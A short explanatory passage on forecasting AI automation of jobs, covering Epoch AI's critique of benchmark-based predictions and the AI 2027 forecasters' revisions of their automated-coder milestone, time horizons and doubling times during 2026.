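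Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that predicting automation from complex benchmarks is fundamentally flawed. It uses GDPval as its example, even though that benchmark's tasks come from real occupations. High scores on separate deliverables don't show whether AI can do the work that connects them.

The AI 2027 forecasters have had trouble with this step too. Their milestone for programming is an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. They originally predicted its date by choosing the horizon such an AI would need. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one after being impressed by Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.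 Kokotajlo also shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This measures an effect on people's actual work, so they don't have to convert a horizon in hours into a job. The best-known forecast of rapid automation therefore no longer depends mainly on METR's chart, and critics of the chart also have to address evidence from inside AI companies.
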